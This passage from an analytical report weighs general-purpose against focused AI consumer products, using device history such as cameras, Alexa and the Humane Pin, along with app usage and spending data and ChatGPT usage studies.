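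Sharing components also makes each extra function cheap. Suppose a screen, battery, processor and case cost $80, and the special parts for a camera, a satnav or a music player cost another $10 each. Three separate devices would cost $270 to make, while one device with all three functions would cost $110. For someone already buying a phone, a built-in camera would add $10 to the cost, while a separate camera would add $90. The separate camera would have to be enough better to justify the extra $80.

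A satnav company had to design a device, manufacture it and get it into shops, whereas a developer with a navigation app could reach phone owners through an app store. In 2009, Google began offering free spoken directions on Android phones. Phone makers didn't need to predict which functions people would want, because other companies could add them later.

The prices of the remaining compact cameras fit this explanation. Digital Camera World reports that 2025 shipments were 2.24% of the 2010 figure by number but 13.3% by value in yen. The average camera was therefore worth about six times as much, roughly ¥62,000 (about $400), up from ¥10,500. Inflation and higher demand could account for some of the increase, but cheap cameras, which phones could most easily replace, had also largely disappeared.

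### What protected the survivors?

Shipments of cameras with interchangeable lenses fell by about two-thirds, compared with 98% for compact cameras. CIPA's members shipped about 20 million of them in 2012, their best year. In 2025 they shipped about 7 million, of which 6.3 million were mirrorless models, the newer design, according to figures in PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026). Professionals and serious hobbyists will pay for a large sensor, which collects more light than a phone's can, and for long lenses, which won't fit in a pocket.

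E-readers also have a physical advantage. Their screens reflect light as paper does, so people can read them in bright sun and only need to charge them every few weeks. Exclusive content probably matters less, because anyone can read Amazon's e-books on a phone. Some readers may also like a device without distractions. *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) advertises tablets that block notifications and other distractions when the owner opens the Kindle app. A general device can block distractions with software, but it would need a different screen to match an e-reader's battery life and readability in sunlight.

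A similar wish to get away from the phone has helped compact cameras recover a little. PetaPixel reports that shipments grew by roughly 30% in 2025 and that many popular models regularly sold out. Digital Camera World (2026) reports that they grew another 16% in the first half of 2026, and attributes this partly to "digital minimalists" who want to take photographs without a phone. But June shipments were lower than a year earlier, and even a few more years of 30% growth would leave the market at a small fraction of its old size.

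For game consoles, exclusive content has been much more important. Nintendo's main Mario and Zelda games run only on Nintendo's machines, which also have buttons and sticks that a touchscreen can't match. Even so, phones can take away many of its sales. According to Nintendo's figures, it sold about 154 million units of the DS, a handheld console from 2004, but only about 76 million of its successor, the 3DS, which came out in 2011, when many people already had games on their phones. Its next handheld, the Switch, which came out in 2017 and also works with a television, has sold more than 150 million.

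Sports watches saved Garmin when drivers began using phones for directions. Its revenue from outdoor and fitness products rose from about $0.4 billion in 2008 to $3.7 billion in 2024, far more than it had ever earned from drivers. Phones gave drivers good enough directions, but a phone in a pocket could not make the measurements that runners and hikers wanted. A watch stays on the wrist, measures heart rate and can record a very long race without running out of power. Many of these watches now also play music and make payments, so Garmin's success can't be credited entirely to single-purpose products.

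### One phone, many apps

Phones replaced single-purpose devices, but most of the software on them still does one job, so Evans treats the smartphone as evidence in favor of focused products. He also describes how apps became better suited to the phone over time. Flickr was a photo-sharing website that added an iPhone app. Instagram then built its product around the phone's camera and used the processor to add filters. Snap and TikTok went further, with products that relied on the touchscreen, video and location.

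This history could favour either general or focused AI, depending on whether a chatbot is more like a phone or an app. People don't have to buy or carry another device to use a second app, so a focused AI app needs a much smaller advantage over ChatGPT than a camera needs over a phone.

Separate products still have some drawbacks. Each app may charge its own subscription, and the user may have to give the same information to all of them. Phone makers have also built in the functions of the simplest apps. Few iPhone owners needed a flashlight app after Apple added a flashlight to the phone's control panel in 2013. An AI app that adds only a few instructions to a general model may be replaced in the same way, while one with its own data or a good way of organising a complicated job should be harder to replace.

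### The Nest thermostat

Nest's thermostat is probably the best-known consumer device that used machine learning to do one job. It went on sale in 2011 for $249, several times the price of a basic thermostat. Google bought Nest for $3.2 billion in 2014 and released a fourth generation of the thermostat in 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't report thermostat sales separately, so the thermostat's many years on the market and the price Google paid for Nest are the main evidence that it succeeded.

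A phone could control a thermostat but not replace it, because something has to connect to the heating system's wires. Most homes already had a thermostat, so Nest didn't have to persuade people they needed one. The owner turned a dial, as before, and never faced a blank text box. Nest's success shows that people will pay extra for AI that improves a familiar object, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose a focused product over a general one, since no general product could do the job.

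### Alexa before 2025

Amazon launched its voice assistant Alexa in 2014 inside the Echo, a smart speaker. Jeff Bezos, who then ran Amazon, was inspired by the spaceship computer in *Star Trek*. Amazon generally sold the Echo at or below cost, hoping that owners would shop by voice.

Owners mostly used the Echo for simple tasks such as setting alarms and checking the weather, according to *Alexa Is in Millions of Households*, a 2024 Wall Street Journal report carried by Kanebridge News. One former senior employee said, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer." In 2022, Fortune cited people who had told the Journal that many customers used Alexa for only a few functions.

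Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents described by Kanebridge News. That figure, often used as a measure of Alexa's failure, also covers Kindles, Fire TV sticks, video doorbells and a home robot called Astro, which cost more than $1 billion to develop. The losses lasted partly because Amazon judged devices by "downstream impact", an estimate of what customers spent elsewhere at Amazon after buying one. If somebody bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's membership scheme, both device teams could claim revenue from the same subscription.

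Alexa was popular but unprofitable, with more than 500 million devices in use or sold by 2024. People bought it as a general assistant and used it as a kitchen timer, but this is weaker evidence for the product claim than it seems, because the old Alexa was not very general. Its software identified the type of request and passed it to a function that engineers had built for that purpose, much like Bundy's "Big Switch". A request that fitted none of the functions usually failed. Owners may have kept to timers and music because those worked, and a speaker without a screen gave them little idea of what else to try.

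### Alexa+ and the return of the general assistant

Alexa+, which Amazon began offering in 2025, runs on large language models from Amazon and Anthropic. It provides a rough test of these two explanations. If people wanted only a timer and a radio, a more capable assistant in the same speaker should barely have changed their behaviour.

Alexa+ seems to have changed people's use of Alexa a lot. When it became available across the United States in February 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that people were interacting with it more than twice as much as with the old version, while still relying on it for the things they had always done. Amazon had earlier reported twice as many conversations, three times as many purchases and five times as many recipe requests. By October, hundreds of millions of customers were using what Amazon (2026) calls "the new Alexa experiences", a phrase that may cover more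 than Alexa+.

These figures probably overstate the change. Many of the first users had asked for access, so they were probably keener than most. A conversation about dinner also takes more turns than a request for a timer, so the number of interactions could double even if people didn't find Alexa useful more often. Still, a fivefold increase in recipe requests is hard to explain if people wanted only the old functions.

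The new version is not better at everything. A reviewer for Consumer Reports found it as good as ChatGPT and Gemini for general knowledge, though it gave the wrong day for a snowstorm. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* describes users' complaints about delays and trouble with simple music requests. For those users, the general assistant did more than before but was worse at its most common job, as Chernev's students expected of the two-in-one toothpaste.

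It is also unclear whether people would pay for Alexa+. Prime members get it at no extra cost, and others pay $19.99 a month for full access. According to Retail Dive (2026), shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at a nearly 25% higher rate. That may mean Alexa+ attracts subscribers, or that people already considering Prime are more likely to try it. Amazon would need to tell these possibilities apart to avoid repeating its mistake with downstream impact. Amazon doesn't publish the devices unit's profits, so outsiders can't tell whether the losses have ended.

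Amazon is putting its general assistant into more focused products. The devices it announced in October include a photo frame and Echo Time, a bedside clock without a camera. Its website and app also have Alexa for Shopping, which more than 400 million customers used in the past year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects this to remain the main AI agent people use in its store. He argues that general agents are not yet more convenient than visiting a shop's own site, and that Amazon's assistant already has the customer's address, payment details and past purchases.

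In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, a general agent from Meta that can shop across many stores, from its site. Meta says shopping is already the most common use of Muse. Amazon's control of its store protects its focused assistant much as exclusive games protect a Nintendo console, so the 400 million users don't show which assistant people would pick if both could buy from Amazon.

### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

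Two start-ups released general AI devices in the spring of 2024. Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, sold the AI Pin, a small computer worn on clothing and controlled by voice or hand gestures. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. Rabbit sold the R1, a pocket device with a touchscreen and a camera, for about $200. Rabbit promised that the R1 would carry out spoken requests, such as ordering food, without the owner having to open an app.

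Humane aimed to sell 100,000 AI Pins but sold about 10,000, according to PYMNTS's *Humane, Whose AI Pin Flopped, to Sell Assets to HP*. Those sales would have brought in about $7 million from the devices themselves, while the company had raised at least $230 million. Fast Company's *HP gambles with the AI Pin acquisition* (2025) reports that returns sometimes exceeded sales. By August 2024, customers had only about 7,000 Pins, according to Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025). HP bought Humane's software, patents and much of its staff for $116 million in February 2025, and almost all of the Pins' functions stopped working ten days later.

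Rabbit sold more than 100,000 R1s, but its founder, Jesse Lyu, said that people used only about 5,000 of them each day, 9to5Google reports. That 5% is very low for a device meant to handle everyday errands, even though many camera owners don't use their cameras every day either. The R1 is a good example of what Thompson and colleagues found in their experiments, that people were keen on a product with many features until they used it.

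Poor performance is enough to explain the failures of both the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1. The reviews in TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup* describe overheating and unreliable answers. The Verge's reviewer waited 13 seconds for the Pin to identify the Brooklyn Bridge, and it got the answer wrong. Reviewers of the R1 complained about its battery and inconsistent software. A focused device with the same faults would have failed as well.

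Both products also duplicated the phone. 9to5Google (2024) found that the most common question about the R1 was why it wasn't simply an app, since a phone already has a touchscreen and a camera. Android Central's *The Rabbit R1 may suck, but it's not 'just an app'* disagrees, noting that enthusiasts have long been able to get software from one Android device partly working on another. Lyu said in Dezeen's *Rabbit reimagines the digital experience with AI-powered R1 device* that Rabbit had not built the R1 to replace the phone. But a buyer who keeps her phone has to carry both devices, and she cares about how much the second one adds. The Pin added even less because it couldn't connect to the owner's phone. Fadell, who met both companies, also blames their attempt to replace the phone.

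The evidence that the devices failed because they were general is weaker. Cult of Mac complains that the Pin could make calls, send messages and identify objects but did nothing especially well. The Verge's David Pierce had hoped to play music on it during walks and leave his phone at home. If it had done that reliably, a few thousand more people might have kept it. But it failed at music too, and it couldn't set a timer, so in practice it was less general than the phone it competed with. General assistants that worked reasonably well on ordinary phones were already popular when the Pin went on sale, which suggests that generality alone didn't put buyers off.

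Newer AI devices avoid some of these problems. In October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced two products from Bee, a brand whose devices listen to conversations and turn them into summaries and to-do lists. One is a wearable, and the other attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. Bee has a narrower purpose than Humane's device had and doesn't require users to give up their phones. If Bee sells well, it will be hard to tell whether the narrower purpose helped, or letting people keep their phones, or improvements in AI since 2024.

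### When focused devices win, and which cases people remember

A general-purpose device usually replaced a single-purpose one when it did the job well enough for most people and they already owned it. Single-purpose devices lasted when they did something a general-purpose device physically couldn't, when their maker controlled content or access that buyers wanted, or when enough people cared about doing one job very well.

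These conditions are easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Compact cameras also had a physical advantage, since many had zoom lenses that phones lacked, and satnavs worked where there was no phone signal, but both still lost out to phones. In 2008, someone could reasonably have argued that compact cameras would survive and that sports watches would lose to the phone. The outcome depended on how many buyers would pay for the remaining difference, which is hard to know before a general product becomes good enough.

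Famous examples can also support almost any conclusion. A writer who favours focused products can compare the Kindle, Nest and the Switch with the Humane Pin, while one who favours general-purpose products can compare the iPhone with the iPod and the satnav. Both selections leave out the many focused gadgets that sold a few thousand units and were forgotten.

Amazon's devices are a slightly fairer sample because one company tried several approaches with the same shops and much the same budget. The Kindle and Ring's video doorbells made money, and more than half of the people who bought a Ring doorbell also bought a security subscription. Amazon dropped two other focused devices, the Halo fitness tracker and Glow, a video-calling device that lasted about a year. Among its general products, the old Echo was hugely popular but never earned what Amazon had hoped, and Astro was still available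 only by invitation nearly three years after its launch. Two of the four focused devices succeeded, a sample too small to establish a success rate but enough to show that doing one job does little by itself to protect a device from failure. A better test would take every consumer device launched in a particular year, classify each as focused or general before looking at its sales, and count how many people were still using it five years later.

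## Which AI products do consumers use and pay for?

Consumers use general assistants far more than any focused AI product, and they spend more on ChatGPT than on any rival. But many of the companies that earn the most from American consumers sell focused tools, often to people who seem to use them for work. General assistants therefore account for a much larger share of users than of the companies that consumers pay.

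### Visits, app users and card spending

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has ranked consumer AI products since 2023. The October 2026 edition, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), lists the 50 websites with the most monthly visits, the 50 phone apps with the most monthly users and, for the first time, the 50 companies where American consumers spend the most by card. In an earlier report for the firm, *State of Consumer AI 2025*, Moore and Moore (2025) argued that the big AI developers leave "huge white space" for focused products. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in that being true, though the numbers behind the rankings come from three outside data companies.

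| Measure | Data from | ChatGPT compared with Gemini | ChatGPT compared with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, August 2026 | Similarweb | 2 times | 6 times |
| Monthly users of the phone app, August 2026 | Sensor Tower | 2.5 times | 14 times |
| Paying subscribers in the US | YipitData | 3 times | 3 times |

In *a16z深度报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, 赵 adds that ChatGPT is the only product to rank first on all three lists. Claude does much better among people who pay for an assistant than among people who only use one, so a ranking by number of users alone would make it look like a minor product.

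Each list is also incomplete. The two traffic lists leave out desktop programs and assistants that work inside messaging apps. They include established products, such as the design service Canva, if generative AI is central to them. Some of Canva's visitors presumably ignore its AI features, so counting them all makes focused AI products look more popular than they are. On the other hand, Andreessen Horowitz now excludes products designed mainly for adult content, most of which are probably focused. They would otherwise make up more than 20% of the web list. The card data cover only the United States and may miss some subscriptions that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store.

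### How many people pay, and how much

Nearly half of US consumers say they use AI, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that Moore cites, and about a quarter use it daily. But only 4.5% of US consumers had a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026, up from 2.1% a year earlier. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that, in the bank PNC's own data, 2% of households paid for generative AI, compared with 5% that spent money on sports betting apps and roughly 25% that paid for streaming. The two estimates of paid AI use may cover different months and count different products.

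OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers in June 2026 (New England Public Media, 2026), which is under 5% of ChatGPT's monthly users. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, thought the number of subscribers could quadruple but said paying users would always be a minority.

Among consumers who do pay, the top 10% account for about half of the spending that YipitData observed. The top 1% account for 19.5% and spend an average of $903 a month, while the bottom half account for 16.6%. If these figures all describe the same group, average spending is about $46 a month across all payers and about $15 in the bottom half. The median is $25, a little more than the price of one ordinary subscription to a general assistant.

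Moore reports that the biggest spenders buy more coding, productivity and creative tools than other payers do, though these tools may not account for most of their spending. The top 1% favour products such as n8n, which automates office tasks, and HeyGen, which makes videos with artificial presenters. Their spending rose 80% in 18 months, according to APPSO's *95%的人不愿为AI付费，1%的超级玩家养活AI圈* (2026), while the median payer's barely grew.

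Hill's *What Link data tells us about AI spending* finds much the same pattern among customers of Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe. Between December 2025 and March 2026, monthly AI spending by the top 10% rose from $183 to $359, while the median rose from $60 to $72. Link's median is more than twice YipitData's, perhaps because Link's customers are unusually keen on new software. The top group's spending on services that build apps from a written description had grown fivefold since January 2025.

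All this is good evidence that focused AI products can make money, but weaker evidence about ordinary consumers. Somebody who spends $903 a month on automation and video software is probably running a business, even if they pay with a personal card, and so resembles Barnes's manufacturer more than a typical household.

Consumers seem to prefer to pay for only one AI product. 赵 reports that only 13% of people who pay for one AI product also pay for another, and APPSO reports that 8% of ChatGPT subscribers also pay for Claude. 赵 infers that most people look for a single product that solves a definite problem. That may be right, but most of them have chosen a general assistant, which suggests that they want one subscription to cover several problems.

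Free users may also matter more in future. By August 2026, ChatGPT's advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. If advertisers pay to reach free users, a product can earn a lot from small, occasional needs that nobody would buy a subscription for. This should help general assistants most, because they have by far the most free users.

### General and focused products among the leaders

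Only seven companies appear on all three of Andreessen Horowitz's lists. ChatGPT and Claude are general assistants, and Perplexity, an AI search engine that answers questions on any subject, is nearly one. The other four are focused. Suno makes music, Photoroom edits product photographs, Canva handles design, and Notion organises notes and documents. Canva and Notion had many customers before they added generative AI, so their success is weaker evidence of what people want from AI than Suno's is.

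Focused products do better on the spending list than on the traffic lists. Superhuman, formerly the writing assistant Grammarly, is fourth by spending, Suno is seventh and ElevenLabs, which produces synthetic voices, is tenth. By web visits, Suno is 19th and ElevenLabs is 25th. Of the 50 companies that receive the most money, 29 are on neither traffic list. Some of these may not be focused, since a general agent that runs inside a messaging app would also be missing from the traffic lists, but the gap shows that a company can earn substantial revenue from AI without a mass audience.

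The AI products people use also vary by device. 数据猿's *a16z第一次给AI App排“赚钱榜”，7个中国团队产品进了Top50* (2026) names the Chinese-made products on the two traffic lists. Of the 12 on the phone list, seven edit photos or videos, such as BeautyCam and CapCut, and three are general assistants. Of the ten on the web list, only two are for video, and the rest are assistants, search tools or agents that take on almost any task. Chinese companies make an unusual number of photo apps, so these proportions won't hold for the full lists. Still, phones have cameras, and people often want to edit a picture they have just taken.

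Phone revenue is much more concentrated in general assistants. *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) uses Sensor Tower's estimates to put revenue from generative AI apps at $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with nearly $1.3 billion going to ChatGPT. ChatGPT earned more than five times as much as the other nine apps in the top ten combined, so those nine made less than $260 million. That leaves at least about $340 million for apps outside the top ten. Much of that money probably went to companions, agents, and image and video generators, which Ma describes as markets with many small sellers.

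The results for 2025 were similar. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* reports that all ten of the most-downloaded AI apps were assistants and puts total revenue from AI apps at more than $5 billion. eMarketer's *GenAI, social apps drive non-gaming app revenues past gaming in 2025* gives $4.33 billion for assistants alone, or at most 87% of the total. Sensor Tower supplied the data for both, as it did for Andreessen Horowitz's phone list, so the three sources do not independently confirm one another. Its estimates also cover only purchases made inside phone apps, and people often pay for professional video software on a computer.

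One of Ma's comparisons makes a focused product look better than it should. Plaud sells a small recorder with an app that transcribes and summarises conversations. The app earns an average of $47 per download, about nine times as much as ChatGPT's. But hardly anyone would download Plaud's app without having bought or at least considered the recorder, while hundreds of millions of people download ChatGPT with no intention of paying. Even ten million downloads at $47 each would bring in $470 million, little more than a third of what ChatGPT earned from phones in one quarter.

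### What people do with ChatGPT

Counting ChatGPT as one general product hides what people do with it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly selected conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. The sample excluded business and education accounts, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, and people who had opted out of sharing data for training.

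One program removed personal details from the messages, and a language model then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context. No researcher read the messages. The researchers grouped the categories into seven topics. To check the method, they compared the model's labels with human labels on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | A year later |
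|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Multimedia, mostly images | 2% | just over 7% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |

Practical guidance includes tutoring, which made up 10.2% of all messages over the year, and how-to advice, at 8.5%. Computer programming made up only 4.2%. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers were moving to specialised coding tools that use the same models through an API. If so, they were replacing a general assistant with focused products for this work.

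ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages also more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew faster. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the split between work and other messages followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. Writing and making visual material were still the most common work uses, but they lost share to more specialised tasks, including health-related documentation.

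Practical guidance, writing and information make up about 77% of ChatGPT messages. But "practical guidance" is a broad category that includes a marathon training plan, a chemistry lesson and fixing a dripping tap, and no existing app except a general assistant helps with all three. The 77% figure therefore doesn't show that people want only a few things from AI, or that a few well-designed products could replace most of ChatGPT.

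The shares also describe messages rather than people. If 300 users divided their requests equally between guidance, writing and information, the published shares would be the same whether each user wanted only one kind of help or all three. In the first case, with 100 users wanting each kind, three focused products would suit everyone. In the second, each user would need three products to replace one.

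OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives some reason to favour the second possibility. It sorted messages into 53 kinds of task and found that, six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds as in their first 28 days, though they were also sending more messages. The count is cumulative, so somebody who translated one menu and never translated anything again still counts as having broadened their use. The finding still shows that many people try tasks other than the one that first brought them to ChatGPT.

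Suppose 23% of a person's requests fall outside the three main topics, and each request is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten requests falls outside those topics is 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or about 93%. Even someone who mostly wants help with writing would therefore have a reason to keep a general assistant for occasional other requests, and may well use it for writing too.

### Images, music, companions and homework

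General assistants have taken over much of casual image-making. When OpenAI added a better image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, the app gained a million users an hour at its peak, Moore and Moore report, and Google's Nano Banana model brought 10 million new users to Gemini in a week. By November 2026, ChatGPT's users were making 1.5 billion images a week, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search* (Siegler, 2026). ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, so this averages slightly more than one image per user.

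Focused image products have survived by serving people who need more than that. Midjourney, known for its distinctive visual style, and Topaz Labs, which sharpens and enlarges pictures, are both on the spending list. Photoroom is on all three lists. A seller with 200 pairs of shoes to photograph wants the same white background behind every pair, and setting that up once in a dedicated tool is easier than asking a chatbot 200 times.

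Single-purpose products had mixed results here too. OpenAI's separate video app, Sora, had more than 12 million downloads by December 2025, but fewer than 8% of its users still used it after 30 days, according to Sensor Tower estimates cited by Moore and Moore. Top consumer apps keep more than 30%. Moore and Moore thought Sora worked well as a creative tool but poorly as a social network. Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user uploads and turns them into audio discussions, did better. Its web audience more than doubled in the year to November 2025. Because NotebookLM runs on Gemini, a general model, it supports the claim about narrow products but not the one about narrow models.

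The case for specialised models is stronger in music. Suno and ElevenLabs both train their own audio models, and both earn more than one would expect from their number of visitors. Anyone can hear a small difference in quality between songs, so a slightly better model may be worth paying for. This advantage may not last, because Google has released its own music model, Lyria 3 Pro, and can offer it to everyone who already uses Gemini.

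Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, earned $150 million on phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. But phone revenue from all generative AI grew 32-fold over the same period, so companion apps' share fell from about a fifth to about 8%.

Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and role play another 0.4%. An earlier estimate, based on online posts, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but Chatterji and colleagues think those posts were unrepresentative. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 2.3% of that is roughly 60 million, which could still be more than a companion start-up handles in total.

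Companion apps may be partly protected by big developers' reluctance to compete with them. A company that sells an assistant to schools and offices has reasons to avoid sexual role play, and APPSO says large firms stay out of the adult market to protect their reputations. This protection depends on company policy rather than any technical advantage, and it weakened a little in July 2025, when xAI added animated companions to Grok, its general assistant.

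Homework help had the opposite outcome. Tutoring accounts for 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, making it one of the product's largest single uses. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, so the true share is probably higher. Chegg, which sells answers and study help to students, told investors in May 2023 that ChatGPT was reducing its growth in new customers. Its annual revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024, though Chegg has also blamed Google's AI summaries for keeping students away from its site.

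Chegg's well-known brand, years of experience and large library of solved problems did not protect it from ChatGPT, which was free. A student with a calculus problem already knows what to ask, so the blank chat box is hardly an obstacle. OpenAI later added Study Mode, which guides students through a problem instead of just answering it. Moore and Moore argue that neither Study Mode nor the other new experiences OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 really caught on, because it is hard to design a first-class product inside an existing chat window. Students had evidently been content with the plain chat window, at least for getting answers. That doesn't show they learned as much, and parents might still pay for a focused tutor that could show better exam results.

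### ChatGPT's share of the market

In June 2026, several news outlets reported that ChatGPT had fallen below half of the market for the first time. The figures, which come from Sensor Tower, measure ChatGPT's share among AI assistants only, so they do not show whether consumers are moving towards specialised products such as Suno.

ChatGPT lost market share mainly to Gemini, another general assistant. In May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that these shares represent more than 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million monthly users, respectively.

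Dividing each user count by the matching share gives about 2.4 billion every time. Sensor Tower therefore seems to calculate shares from the sum of every assistant's users, which counts a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. On that measure, ChatGPT can lose share without losing users, and it was still growing. Sensor Tower (2026) reports that ChatGPT's phone app reached a billion monthly users in May. ChatGPT's share of web visits, which doesn't depend on how many people use two assistants, also fell, from 66% in July 2025 to 50% in March 2026. By then Gemini had 22% and Claude 10%.

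People switched products for reasons that had little to do with specialisation. Google puts Gemini on Android phones and in its other services. Claude's rise in the United States was partly political. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) describes a surge in people deleting ChatGPT after OpenAI made an agreement with the Department of War and Anthropic declined one. For the first five days of March, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT.

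Of the three, Claude is the closest to a specialist. Anthropic aims most of its new products at professionals, and 7.3% of Claude's paying consumers choose a plan that costs at least $100 a month, compared with 1.3% for Google's equivalent and 1.1% for ChatGPT's. *AI助理掀戰火，市場走向專業分化，超級App恐難出線* (葉, 2026) reports an argument that people already divide their work between assistants, using Claude for code and ChatGPT for general questions, much as Adam Smith's pin-makers each did one part of the job. Workers gain from specialising partly because practice at one job takes time away from another. A model can answer a legal question and a coding question at the same time, so the comparison fits companies, which have limited staff and attention, better than it fits models. Claude also accepts almost any request, so its growth is evidence at most that a general assistant can do well with a particular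 kind of customer.

### Muse and the new Siri

If assistants can book restaurants and order groceries, people may have less reason to open separate apps. Meta's Muse, which launched on 9 September 2026, is an early test of this. After 40 days it had 10.9 million downloads in two countries and about 2.5 million daily users, 葉 reports. That is a healthy start for a new app, and the rate of daily use is much higher than the 5% for Rabbit's R1, though many of Muse's users had only just downloaded it. Downloads grew more slowly than those of Threads, Meta's social network, which had 15 million in the same two countries in its first 22 days.

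Amazon blocked Muse, but Shopify, Instacart, OpenTable, Expedia and Ticketmaster agreed to official connections with it. Someone who asks Muse to book a table may therefore still be using OpenTable without seeing it. OpenTable keeps the booking but loses the chance to show that person other restaurants, and it may eventually have to pay Meta for the referral. Meta has described plans to charge for transactions but had not started by October.

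Early evidence about demand is mixed. Noah Shinn, founder of a rival assistant called Instinct, says that 40% of its early customers link a bank card within three weeks, and that those who buy something through it spend an average of $1,300 a month, about half of it on travel. But a review of 1,502 examples from early users' group chats found that they mostly discussed programming and technical automation, which is not how most households would use an assistant. Siegler thinks that using assistants in place of apps hasn't taken off yet, and points to a report that almost nobody books an Uber through an AI agent. Booking in Uber's own app already takes only a few taps, though, which leaves little for an agent to improve.

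Apple's design keeps apps. In autumn 2026 it released a developer preview that lets any app offer its content and actions to Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its voice assistant. A person can then ask Siri to check a delivery or place an order, and Siri does this through an app already on the phone. It can also combine several actions for a more complicated request. This somewhat resembles Bundy's "Big Switch", except that a general model now chooses among the specialised systems and can interpret requests nobody planned for.

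The full version is due in 2027, so there are no usage figures yet. Siegler notes that Apple has overpromised on Siri for 15 years, but thinks the approach could preserve apps, because people already know how to install them and generally trust Apple more than OpenAI or Meta.

Even if Apple succeeds, a focused app that Siri operates in the background would lose the benefit of its buttons and menus. A delivery company could accept that loss because its customers care about the parcel, and an accounting program would keep at least some of its value because of its rules and records. The loss would be unacceptable for a photo editor, whose users need to see the picture. An app that mainly offers a convenient form for a simple request is at much greater risk, whether the assistant that fills in the form comes from Meta or Apple.

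## Do consumers want more capable models?

ChatGPT's popularity shows that people like a product that can do many things, but they might not pay more for it or use it more if its model became more capable. In that case, consumer demand could do little to push developers towards greater general capability, even if general assistants kept most of the market.

The "good enough" argument is that most everyday tasks need a fixed amount of intelligence. Once a model can write a sensible packing list, for example, a cleverer model will write much the same one. People should then care more about price, speed and tone. Barnes relies on this idea when he expects developers to turn to specialised applications.

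### An easy task and a hard task

Suppose a model's capability runs from 0 to 100, and a household wants help with two tasks. The invented figures below show what the household would pay each month.

| Capability | Easy task: wording emails | Hard task: doing the accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2.50 | $0 | $2.50 |
| 40 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| 60 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| 80 | $5 | $20 | $25 |
| 100 | $5 | $40 | $45 |

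The value of help with emails levels off at a capability of 40. Help with the accounts is worth nothing until capability passes 60, because below that the household would have to redo all the work. Above 60, each extra point is worth another dollar.

The model gets much better between 40 and 60, but nobody would pay more for it. Customers surveyed at that stage would be satisfied and uninterested in a stronger model, yet the next 20 points would be worth $20 a month to this household. A household that only writes emails would never pay more than $5 a month and should choose the cheapest model that reaches 40. The good-enough argument therefore depends on how many people have hard tasks that AI can't yet do well.

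### Who used reasoning models?

A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it slower but usually better at hard questions. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users had to pick one from a menu to use it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, did so on a given day (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Plus subscribers were already paying for these models, so the subscription price can't be why so few used them.

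GPT-5, released that month, came with a router, software that chose a fast model or a reasoning model for each question. Daily use of reasoning quickly rose to 7% among free users and 24% among Plus subscribers. The model menu had evidently been part of the reason use was low before. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* notes that most users don't know ChatGPT has different models, and many who do can't tell which one suits a question. However, the new figures measure what the router chose, so they don't show that people preferred the answers.

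Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for most people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan would get the fast model by default. AI News' *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) reports that a source told WIRED the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, told WIRED that speed and tone tend to matter most in consumer chatbots.

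This is probably the best behavioural evidence for the good-enough argument. Free users got stronger answers without asking or paying, and apparently came back less often. But the stronger answers could take minutes, so the wait may have put users off even if they valued the quality. Reasoning models also cost more to run, which gave OpenAI a reason to remove the router whatever users thought of it.

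### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

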